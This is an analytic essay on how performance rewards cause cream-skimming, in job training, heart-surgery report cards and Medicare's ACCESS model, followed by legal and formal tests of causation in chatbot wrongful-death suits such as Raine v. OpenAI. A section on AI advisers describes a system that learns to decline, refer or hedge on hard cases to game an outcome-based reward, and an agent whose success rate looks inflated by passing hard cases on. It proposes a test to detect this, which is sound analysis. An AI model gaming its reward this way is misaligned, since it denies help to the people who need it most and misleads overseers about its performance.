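Studies disagree about how much cream-skimming occurred. One, which Heckman and colleagues review, compared people who enrolled in Tennessee in 1987 with eligible people in national surveys. In Tennessee, 70.7% of participants found jobs, and the study estimated that 61.6% would have done so if eligible people had joined at random. But the centres may not have caused that gap, because many eligible people never apply. In a study of four other centres, people with less than ten years of schooling often had not heard of the programme.

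The four-centre study also found that Black applicants, people who had not finished high school, people from poorer families and people without recent work were less likely than others to enrol once a centre had accepted them. Staff had the most influence at this stage, so this is better evidence of cream-skimming, although some applicants may have chosen to drop out.

Researchers found that caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, instead favoured applicants with low predicted earnings, apparently because they wanted to help the people in greatest need. Although this was only one centre, it shows that rewarding an organisation doesn't always change what its staff do. Caseworkers could not receive the money themselves. In Cook County, Illinois, where the centre wrote performance targets into its contracts with training providers, managers and caseworkers strongly emphasised placing people in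 jobs at low cost.

Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, concluded from a wider review that such systems induced cream-skimming and other strategic behaviour but did not raise the average effect of training. Jeffrey Smith co-wrote both reviews. They are compatible because Heckman and colleagues accept that some selection took place, but argue that it did little harm to the programme's total benefit.

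If training raises everyone's earnings by the same amount, admitting different people changes who benefits but not the total gain. A randomized trial at 16 centres was used to check whether gains were equal. It gave some accepted applicants access to the programme and kept others out for 18 months. Most groups of participants did not differ clearly in how much they gained.

Gains did differ between some groups. Over 30 months, women on welfare gained about $3,600, while other women appeared to lose about $900. Women on welfare also tended to do worse on the measures that states rewarded, so a centre that avoided them would have turned away people who gained more. Among men, those who already had jobs gained about $2,800 over 18 months, while those who were not looking for work appeared to lose about $2,200. However, only five of the 32 tests for such differences were significant, and chance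 alone would produce one or two.

In a 2011 chapter, Heckman and colleagues concluded that cream-skimming may have made the programme slightly more efficient. On this evidence, the stronger objection to cream-skimming is that it was unfair, since Congress had meant the programme for the people most in need.

### Good results did not mean large effects

The trial revealed a more basic problem with the rewards. Heckman and colleagues sorted participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and work history. They used the trial's control group to estimate how much the programme had raised each group's earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. They then checked whether the groups with the best short-run results had also gained the most.

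The study compared four reward measures with four long-run effects, separately for men and women, making 32 comparisons. In 20 of these, groups with better short-run results had smaller long-run gains. No reward measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in effects between groups. The closest relationship was in the wrong direction, with smaller gains in employment over 18 months for groups of women who had higher wages on leaving the programme.

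One likely reason is that good training can lead people to take further courses. Those who do earn less for a while and more later, so a centre that helped them might score badly at 13 weeks.

Heckman and colleagues describe the correlation as essentially zero, which is a little stronger than their data support. The estimated effects for small groups contain a lot of chance error, which would partly hide a real relationship. For men, an employment rate 10 points higher at 13 weeks went with an earnings gain about $1,900 larger over 30 months (95% interval roughly zero to $3,800). But five earlier studies of training and welfare programmes also had mostly negative or mixed results. The most favourable one covered a course only for home health aides, whose graduates had less reason to go on to further training.

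A state that rewarded centres on these measures was therefore paying for something only loosely related to what it wanted, even if no centre picked clients to improve its results.

### Risk adjustment

The federal government did try to allow for differences between centres. It gave states a formula that changed each centre's target according to its participants' characteristics and the local economy. This is called risk adjustment, and its simplest form is

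adjusted score = actual success rate − success rate expected for clients with the same recorded characteristics.

For the two careers advisers, this gives 85 − 80 = 5 and 65 − 50 = 15, which ranks them correctly. The subtraction works because the auditor knows how each adviser's clients would have done without advice.

Suppose half of the clients have a 70% chance of finding work and half have a 30% chance. An adviser can tell the two groups apart after a short conversation, but the auditor's records don't distinguish them, so the auditor expects a 50% success rate for every client.

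| | Actual success rate | Expected rate | Adjusted score | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful adviser who takes everyone | 65% | 50% | +15 | +15 |
| Useless adviser who takes only the more promising half | 70% | 50% | +20 | 0 |

The useless adviser scores higher because the formula counts the clients' advantage as the adviser's skill. Unrecorded severity causes the same error in hospital data, but here the adviser also has a financial reason to look for differences between clients that the auditor can't see. Adding more facts to the formula helps only until the adviser finds something else that predicts success.

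PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, says that one formula used by Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, explains only 12% of the variation in patients' spending. Doctors could select patients who will cost less than the formula predicts, but only by using the part of the remaining 88% that they can predict themselves. That part is probably much less than the whole, because doctors can't predict most accidents and sudden illnesses any better than the formula can.

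An auditor can solve the problem by assigning clients to advisers at random and counting the outcomes of everyone assigned, including those the adviser turned away. The Kenyan trial similarly counted patients whose clinicians ignored the AI tool.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

Surgeons may select patients to protect their reputations even when no payment depends on the results. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on the results of coronary bypass operations to help patients find good surgeons and to encourage the others to improve.

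A surgeon can improve their published death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Suppose 800 patients are moderately ill and 200 are severely ill, and surgery lowers the death rate from 4% to 2% in the moderate group and from 30% to 20% in the severe group.

| | Deaths after surgery | Death rate on the report card | Deaths among all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons operate on everyone | 56 of 1,000 | 5.6% | 56 |
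| Surgeons operate only on moderate cases | 16 of 800 | 2.0% | 76 |

The published rate falls by almost two-thirds even though 20 more people die. Perfect risk adjustment would remove the surgeons' reward for refusing severe cases, but a surgeon who examines a patient often knows things that are not recorded on the form.

To detect this, a researcher has to follow the patients who might have had surgery as well as those who did. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, did so with national Medicare records, comparing changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They found that report cards made surgeons and hospitals more selective. According to a summary from the University of Bristol, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

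As NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains, the report cards also had a benefit, because more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But overall, Dranove and colleagues found that patients used more medical resources and had worse health, especially the sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off "at least in the short run".

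That qualification matters because surgeons can start refusing patients at once but may need years to improve their work. A study of the early years could therefore capture most of the harm but little of the benefit. Only two states published results, so other changes in their health systems could also have affected the comparison.

Later researchers disagreed about how to separate selection from improvement. Publishing results affects both which surgeons patients choose and which patients surgeons accept, so a change in who has surgery could come from either. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying results that only hospitals see. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) objects that surgeons have less reason to select patients when results are private, so finding no selection then is weak evidence about what happens when results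 are public. The post concludes that report cards improve quality and affect patient selection only when they are public. Even if that is right, better surgery does not help the patients whom surgeons turn away, and the early result for Medicare patients as a whole was still negative.

### Paying for improvement

Another approach pays for each client's improvement from their own starting point, so an adviser gains nothing from choosing people who are already healthy or well paid. The programme that replaced the Job Training Partnership Act included such a measure, based on the rise in participants' earnings. One of the five earlier studies that Heckman and colleagues describe found that changes in wages and weeks worked tracked the estimated effects of training much better than whether people had a job soon afterwards did. But no measure was reliable for every group and programme.

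Paying for improvement encourages a different kind of selection, because it rewards advisers for choosing people who are about to improve anyway. These include people whose earnings dropped temporarily before training, a pattern that complicated LaLonde's test. Someone who usually earns $2,000 a month but earned $500 just before joining will show a gain of $1,500 by returning to their usual earnings, while someone who always earns $500 will show no gain unless the training works.

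Health measurements have the same weakness. If a person's blood pressure averages 140 but measures 150 on the day they enrol, there is about an even chance that a later reading will be at least 10 points lower without treatment. Averaging several readings from different days would reduce this problem, but wouldn't remove real changes that the adviser didn't cause.

### Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare is now paying for improvement on a large scale through ACCESS, a ten-year voluntary test of technology-supported care for chronic conditions. Organisations can use tools such as remote monitoring, therapy apps and AI-guided exercise under a clinician's supervision. PALTmed (2026) reported in April that Medicare had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had not treated Medicare patients before.

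The programme began on July 5, 2026, and covers early and established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression and anxiety. According to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026), the programme will add heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation in spring 2027. The first-year fee ranges from $180 to $420 per patient, and Medicare withholds half of its share of each payment until it has assessed the results (Mondaq, *CMS ACCESS Model Update*).

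*Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets targets that depend on where each patient starts. A patient with high blood pressure, for example, can meet the target by lowering the upper reading by 10 points or by getting it below the recommended level of 130. In the first year, an organisation earns the full fee if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets. Below 50%, the fee falls in proportion, so an organisation at 40% earns 80% of the fee, but no organisation loses more than half. CMS says the threshold rises with each year of participation.

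These rules still make some patients more profitable than others. A patient with a blood pressure of 132 and no other problem needs to lower it by only 3 points. Another patient may start at 170 and also have to improve cholesterol, weight and blood sugar, but the fee is the same if both receive the same type of care. In the track with a $360 fee, replacing one patient who misses a target with one who meets them all earns an organisation about $720 if its success rate is between 25% and 50%, and nothing extra if its rate is above 50%. Organisations in the 25% to 50% range therefore have the strongest financial reason to select patients.

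CMS limits how organisations can select patients. It excludes some patients itself, such as pregnant people, frail people over 80, and people with advanced kidney disease, dementia or severe heart failure. Because these exclusions are public and apply to every organisation, none gains an advantage from them, although the programme's results will provide little evidence about such patients. Organisations can ask CMS to approve further exclusions but can't exclude a whole condition. They can drop a patient only for limited reasons, such as a move out of the area or a loss of contact despite real efforts to reach them. If a patient needs more care than an organisation can provide, it has to refer the patient to a suitable clinician.

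Organisations can still influence who applies, because they can advertise directly to patients. The payment formula also counts only patients who complete the 12 months. Suppose 45 of an organisation's 100 patients meet their targets, which earns 90% of the fee. If ten patients who would have missed their targets leave early, the success rate becomes 45 out of 90, or 50%, and the organisation earns the full fee for each remaining patient. Patients may have good reasons to leave, and can choose to do so after 90 days, but an organisation that neglects its hardest cases could benefit when they leave.

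CMS will publish risk-adjusted results for each organisation. This gives organisations above 50% a reason to keep improving, but it has the same weakness as the surgeons' report cards. The strongest safeguard is a randomized control group: in the first year, CMS is assigning about one in ten people who try to enrol to wait at least 12 months with their usual care. The assignment happens after an organisation has attracted a patient, so choosing easy patients can't by itself create a difference between the groups.

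The control group is meant for evaluating the whole programme, though, and CMS may shrink or drop it in later years. It could also help compare individual organisations if they are large enough. With nine patients enrolled for every one in the control group, detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share who meet their targets would take about 960 people, and detecting an increase from 80% to 85% would take about 5,500. Someone would also have to measure the control patients' blood pressure and symptoms, since organisations report these only for the patients they enrol. CMS plans to use insurance claims, surveys and other data for its evaluation.

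### How an AI adviser could choose its cases

CMS connects its payment rule with a wider trend toward pricing AI services by results. Some companies that sell AI customer-service agents, for example, charge for each case the agent resolves. Sellers can afford to go unpaid when the software fails because running it on one more case costs little.

Suppose a shop receives 700 easy questions and 300 hard ones. Its staff resolve 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, or 84.5% overall. The shop then buys an AI agent that also resolves 95% of the easy questions but passes every hard one to the staff. The records show a 95% success rate for the agent and 60% for the staff, although the shop resolves the same number of questions as before. The agent may save the shop money, but the comparison does not show who is better at the work. If the seller is paid for each resolved case, and a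 case counts as resolved when the customer stops writing, the seller also gets paid for customers who give up.

An AI adviser could select cases without formally rejecting anyone. It could decline to answer a difficult question, or tell the person to see a professional. It could also list the arguments for and against taking a job, so that no outcome would count against its advice. Each of these is sometimes the right response, so selection is hard to spot in any one conversation.

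A developer could accidentally train an AI system to choose easy cases. Suppose training gives the system 1 point when a client it advises succeeds, −1 when the client fails and 0 when it declines to advise. If advice would raise a client's chance of success from 30% to 45%, the expected score for advising is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the system learns to decline. If a client has an 80% chance with or without advice, the expected score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the system learns to advise that client even though the advice doesn't help.

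Scoring the result of everyone who asks, whether or not the system advises them, removes this incentive. Declining to advise the client with a 30% chance would then score −0.40 on average, so advising that client would score better. The developer would have to follow up people who were refused or referred elsewhere, which is harder than tracking the system's willing clients.

The evidence of selection described here comes from training centres and hospitals. The argument that AI advisers would also select cases is based only on their incentives. ACCESS can't yet show whether organisations that use AI select patients, because its first 12-month care periods end in the summer of 2027.

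A developer could test early for whether a model learns to select easy cases by training two copies on the same mix of cases. One copy would be scored only on the clients it advises, and the other on everyone who asks. Both would then receive a fresh set of cases in random order. The first copy has learned to select easy cases if it refers or hedges more often on hard ones and the people it turns away do worse than similar people whom the other copy advises.

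## Lawsuits over chatbot conversations: crediting or blaming one cause among many

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In a lawsuit like this one, the court has to decide what caused one person's death, whereas trials and hospital records show, at best, how advice affects people on average. The transcripts show what Adam and the chatbot wrote, but they don't show what Adam would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

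### What the two sides say

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon started telling it about suicidal thoughts, according to TechSpot. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, his parents allege that GPT-4o became his confidant, encouraged self-harm and gave him instructions. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. They call the model's design a "substantial factor" in his death and say the injuries he suffered before he died were a "direct and proximate result" of that design.

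The complaint rests on two counterfactuals, each supporting a claim that could succeed without the other. The claim that the design was defective compares ChatGPT with a version that ended such conversations, as the parents say ChatGPT already did when users asked for copyrighted text. The claim that OpenAI failed to warn people compares it with the same chatbot plus a warning, which the parents say would have led them to prevent or monitor Adam's use and made him more sceptical of the chatbot.

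OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that Adam had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed Adam's misuse of the product. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* adds that the company questioned how far any "cause" could be identified. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

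The two counts, 377 flagged messages and more than 100 referrals to help, can both be right, but neither shows what different replies would have changed. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether he would have died anyway. But they may also have made him more vulnerable to a harmful reply, and American courts generally hold defendants responsible for harm to an unusually vulnerable person. OpenAI could rerun the old conversations with stronger safeguards to see how the replies would differ, but that wouldn't show how Adam would have responded to them.

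### Where the cases stand

The first suit against a chatbot company over a user's death concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. The case was settled, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), so no jury decided what caused the death.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In August, the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over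 Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The Raine case is still pending.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight state attorneys general in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October complaints mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety.

A central dispute in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. Winning that argument would not end the cases, because the families also allege negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will turn on causation and on the facts of each case.

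The number of suits is not evidence of an average effect, because ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide after using it even if it influenced no one. An average effect of zero also would not defeat the Raines' claim, because a chatbot could cause some deaths and prevent others.

### The legal tests

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test: would the harm have happened without the defendant's conduct? In potential-outcomes notation, Y(1) is the outcome with the conduct and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The conduct is a but-for cause if Y(1) is harm and Y(0) is no harm. Nobody observes Y(0), so a civil court asks only whether the claim is more likely than not to be true.

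The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. If two careless campers start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, then neither camper is a but-for cause and both would escape liability under the test.

California's courts use the substantial-factor test, which is why the phrase appears in the Raines' complaint. A substantial factor must have contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test still applies in most cases. It does not apply when independent causes were each enough to produce the harm, as with the two fires.

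John Wihbey, a media researcher, told Northeastern University that it may be hard to prove that a chatbot alone caused a death when the person may also have lost a partner, been drinking or had poor medical care. This is a real problem of evidence, but the plaintiffs do not have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. If Adam would have lived without the alleged defect, the defect was a but-for cause, even if there were many others.

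Under the doctrine of proximate cause, a defendant is generally liable only for harm that is closely enough connected to the conduct, and courts often ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Another person's free decision can break the connection. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as such a decision, with exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), for example, a California appeals court said that a negligent defendant could be liable if the negligence had left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. Whether a decision breaks the connection matters for all advice, because advice affects outcomes only through the recipient's decisions.

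A causal claim also has to specify the harm. The Daily Journal (2026) describes two suits about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The same ChatGPT conversations could have caused one death and not the other. One suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the other whether it contributed to the suicide. In April, a federal judge refused to pause the second suit because the first might not settle all its issues.

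Some cases involve more specific advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's seizure medicine. Doctors know that stopping such medicine can be dangerous. Lawyers call this general causation, meaning that the exposure can cause this kind of harm. The parents must still show specific causation, meaning that it did so here. Their daughter might have stopped the medicine anyway, or followed a different schedule with the same result.

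### What an average says about one case

Suppose 6% of people exposed to something suffer a harm, and 4% of similar unexposed people do. One exposed person suffers the harm and sues. The probability of necessity is the chance that this person would have avoided the harm without the exposure. The two rates do not determine that probability, because populations with the same rates can have different probabilities of necessity.

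| Per 1,000 people | Exposure never prevents harm | Exposure prevents some harm | Exposure prevents as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed either way | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Harmed only if exposed | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Harmed only if not exposed | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Unharmed either way | 940 | 925 | 900 |
| Probability of necessity | 20/60 = 33% | 35/60 = 58% | 60/60 = 100% |

In every column, 60 people are harmed with exposure and 40 without it. Even a perfect trial with millions of participants could not distinguish the columns, because no one can observe the same participant's outcome both with and without exposure.

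Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the general limits. If p₁ is the rate of harm with exposure and p₀ the rate without it, then

highest of 0 and (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ lowest of 1 and (1 − p₀)/p₁.

Here the lower limit is 0.02/0.06 = 1/3. The second term of the upper limit is 0.96/0.06 = 16, so the upper limit is 1. These limits assume that there is no confounding, that the two rates are known exactly, and that these rates apply to people like the plaintiff. If the exposure also never prevents the harm, an assumption called monotonicity, the probability equals the lower limit.

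Monotonicity is doubtful for a chatbot that sometimes persuades people to get help. Without that assumption, if the rates of harm with and without exposure are held fixed, the more people the chatbot saves, the more likely it is to have caused the harm to any exposed person who was harmed. The probability passes 50% if it saves more than 10 people in 1,000. A company that defends itself by pointing to the users it has helped may therefore strengthen the plaintiff's case, unless the evidence about those users also shows that the rate of harm with exposure is lower than people thought.

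Some American courts have asked whether an exposure at least doubled the risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court wanted evidence that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The reasoning is that when the risk more than doubles, the lower limit, 1 − p₀/p₁, exceeds one half, so without confounding, causation is more likely than not. Causation can also be more likely than not when the risk less than doubles, because the true probability may be well above the lower limit. In the example, the risk rises only by a factor of 1.5, yet the exposure is more likely than not to have been necessary in two of the three columns.

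### Narrowing the range

Facts about the plaintiff can narrow the range. Suppose half the population has some trait, such as a history of depression. With exposure, harm rises from 3% to 11% among people with the trait and falls from 5% to 1% among the others. The overall rates are still 4% without exposure and 6% with it. For a harmed person with the trait, the probability of necessity is at least 8/11, or 73%. For a harmed person without it, the lower limit is zero. Accounting for differences between people, like those between the shop owners in Kenya, can therefore make it possible to decide a case that the average leaves open.

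Ordinary records can also add information that a trial lacks. In Tian and Pearl's invented example, 16 of 1,000 people given a drug in a trial die, compared with 14 of 1,000 who aren't given it. From the trial alone, the probability of necessity is at least 1/8. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who choose the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who don't.

The trial implies that if none of these 2,000 people took the drug, 28 would die. Among those who avoided it, 28 did die, so nobody who chose it would have died without it, and the drug must have killed the two who took it and died. Confounding usually makes such records less reliable, but here it provides the missing information because it shows that people who choose the drug are unusually healthy.

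But the example does not account for chance. If one more person had died in the trial's untreated group, the trial would predict 30 deaths without the drug instead of 28. Two people who chose the drug might then have died without it, and the lower limit would fall from 1 to 0.

Nobody has comparable figures for suicide after chatbot conversations. A trial that withheld help from people in crisis to measure deaths would be unethical, and it would have to be enormous because suicide is rare. People in distress may also talk to chatbots more, which would confound comparisons based on ordinary records. The court will have to rely mainly on the transcripts and on testimony from experts and people who knew Adam.

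### Causes that fail the but-for test

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define causation in a way that handles cases like the two fires. Their definitions are easiest to compare in a small example. A patient recovers if they take a medicine and either an AI system or a doctor recommended it, perhaps because a recommendation includes the right dose. All three things happened. In symbols,

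recovery = patient takes medicine AND (AI recommends OR doctor recommends).

The AI's advice and the doctor's recommendation both fail the but-for test, because either would have been enough without the other. Taking the medicine is a but-for cause of the recovery, because the patient would not have recovered without it.

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The version used here is the simpler one in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern–Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). It starts from a model that states how each event depends on others. An event, or a set of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

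1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the event would have changed the outcome, possibly while holding some other facts as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the event would meet the second condition.

The patient still recovers if only the AI's advice changes, whatever else stays fixed, but not if the doctor's recommendation changes too. The two recommendations together are therefore an actual cause of the recovery, and the AI's advice is part of that cause. Under the 2005 version, the AI's advice is a cause by itself, because that version allows the analyst to suppose that the doctor had said nothing.

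The second condition matters most when one adviser is a backup for another. Suppose the doctor stays silent because the AI has already recommended the medicine, but would have recommended it if the AI had not. Under the but-for test, the AI's advice again made no difference. Under the 2015 definition, the analyst can hold the doctor's actual silence fixed and remove the AI's advice. The patient then does not recover, so the AI's advice is a cause on its own, which is what most people would say.

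The answer depends on the causal model. Nobody disputes the rule in the medicine example, because it is invented. For Adam Raine, the model would need to include how he would have responded to different replies, and the two sides disagree about that. It would also need to include the right omissions. Anyone's failure to intervene counts as a but-for cause if intervening would have prevented the death, so many people's omissions could qualify. Courts narrow these down by asking who had a duty to act.

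### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number. An event's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the event became a but-for cause. If the event is not a cause at all, its responsibility is zero. They used an earlier version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, but the 2015 version gives the same figures here.

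For the patient's decision to take the medicine, k is 0 and responsibility is 1. The AI's advice would make a difference only if the doctor's recommendation were removed, so its k is 1 and its responsibility is 1/2. The doctor's recommendation also has a responsibility of 1/2. These figures add up to 2 because they are not shares of a total. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, each voter has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote could decide the result.

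Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility an agent could expect to have, given what it knew before it acted. Suppose the AI's developer believed that the patient would certainly take the medicine and that there was a 20% chance of the doctor recommending it too. The AI's expected responsibility is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. This figure doesn't depend on what the doctor later does, so it avoids outcome bias. In the case over Adam's death, the 377 flagged messages are relevant to blame because they bear on what OpenAI knew or should have known, though they are weak evidence of whether different replies would have saved him.

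### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives each contributor a share of the credit for a result. Suppose the contributors join one at a time. Each one's share is the change in the result when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Who completes the recovery |
|---|---|
| Patient, AI, doctor | AI |
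| Patient, doctor, AI | Doctor |
| AI, patient, doctor | Patient |
| Doctor, patient, AI | Patient |
| AI, doctor, patient | Patient |
| Doctor, AI, patient | Patient |

The patient completes the recovery in four of the six orders, and so gets 2/3 of the credit. The AI and the doctor get 1/6 each. The next table compares this split with the results of the other tests.

| Test | Patient takes medicine | AI's advice | Doctor's advice |
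|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Yes | No | No |
| Substantial factor | Yes | Probably, as one of two sufficient causes | Probably, as one of two sufficient causes |
| Probability of necessity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual cause (2015) | Yes | Part of one | Part of one |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Proximate cause would not separate the three, since recovery is a foreseeable result of each.

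Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole result.
- **Symmetry:** contributors who always add the same amount get the same share.
- **Null player:** a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** a contributor's share of two results combined is the sum of its shares of each.

The axioms suit partners dividing a profit, but they are less convincing as a theory of responsibility. Symmetry gives the doctor and the AI equal shares even if the doctor examined the patient and the AI guessed. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the recovery, even though either adviser alone would have been enough. Additivity makes the mathematics work, but credit for saving a life and credit for relieving pain may not belong in one sum.

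The shares also depend on how the analyst describes the case.

| Description | Patient | AI | Doctor | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | not counted |
| A pharmacist who had to supply the medicine also counts | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| The AI and the doctor count as one clinic | 1/2 | 1/2 for the clinic | – | not counted |
| Without its good advice, the AI would have recommended a useless dose, and the patient would have obeyed it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | not counted |

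Counting the pharmacist halves the AI's share, although the AI did nothing different. Merging the two advisers raises their combined share from 1/3 to 1/2. The last row changes the baseline, which is what would have happened in place of the AI's advice, from silence that would have left the doctor in charge to bad advice that would have overridden the doctor. The but-for test also depends on the baseline, and the AI's advice passes it in the last row. But adding a pharmacist does not change the test's result.

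### Why a share is not an effect

Suppose 600 patients recover as in the original example. The AI's Shapley value is 100 recoveries. If the hospital switched off the AI, all 600 patients would still recover, because the doctors would give the same advice. If it removed both the AI's and the doctors' recommendations, none of the patients would recover, although the two advisers' shares add up to only 200. A hospital deciding whether to pay for the AI needs to know the effect of switching off the AI alone, which is zero.

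The total benefit to be divided is also an estimate. If 30% of such patients would recover without any of the three contributors, the three share only 70 percentage points of benefit, and the AI's part falls from 16.7 points to 11.7. Estimating that 30% requires a trial or one of its substitutes. If a company applies the Shapley value to raw success rates, the resulting shares will include the effects of confounding as well as the benefit.

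Dividing responsibility is still useful when several parties have to share a cost. California juries assign percentages of fault, which gives OpenAI one reason to raise Adam's alleged misuse. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that the Shapley value fits the way American law divides damages among several wrongdoers. But a jury's percentages also reflect how badly each party behaved, which the Shapley value can include only if the analyst builds it into the description of the case.

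### Long sequences of human and AI decisions

A long conversation contains many pieces of advice. The Raines say that Adam and ChatGPT came to exchange more than 650 messages a day, and each reply could affect what he wrote next. Scoring the replies one by one can make each instance of harmful advice seem less serious when the chatbot repeats it. Suppose a chatbot gives the same harmful advice twice, and either reply would have been enough to cause the harm. Each reply has a responsibility of 1/2, whereas a single harmful reply would have had a responsibility of 1.

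Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) address this kind of problem in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They argue that a method for attributing responsibility should consider how many actual causes an agent took part in, and whether the agent could manipulate its own degree of responsibility. In the example, treating both replies as one contributor restores the chatbot's responsibility to 1. The Raines' design claim has a similar advantage, because it concerns the system that produced all the replies.

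A later paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2025), separates the routes by which an early decision affects the outcome. Suppose an AI's treatment recommendation lowers a patient's chance of survival from 80% to 60%. If the patient had still received the treatment but the doctor had later acted as they would have without the recommendation, the chance would have been 75%. The treatment itself therefore accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points lost, and the doctor's later decisions in response to it account for the other 15.

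When several people or AI systems make the later decisions, the method uses the Shapley value to divide those 15 points among them. This is sounder than dividing raw results, because the effect has been estimated first. Each share shows how much of the effect passed through one participant's decisions. It doesn't establish fault, since a doctor, for example, may have responded sensibly to misleading advice.

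Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that methods based on actual causation and Shapley values put too much blame on whoever contributed most to the outcome. They propose judging each party partly by what it should have been expected to know. This is closer to how courts treat negligence, but someone still has to decide what a doctor, a company or a 16-year-old should have known.

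Researchers have tried the decomposition method on a simulated game and a sepsis simulator, where they can replay the same case with one decision changed. Hospital records and chat logs don't allow that, so an analyst has to assume how the same patient or user would have responded if the decision had been different. The 6% and 4% example shows that even perfect data on averages can leave the probability of causation anywhere between one third and 1.
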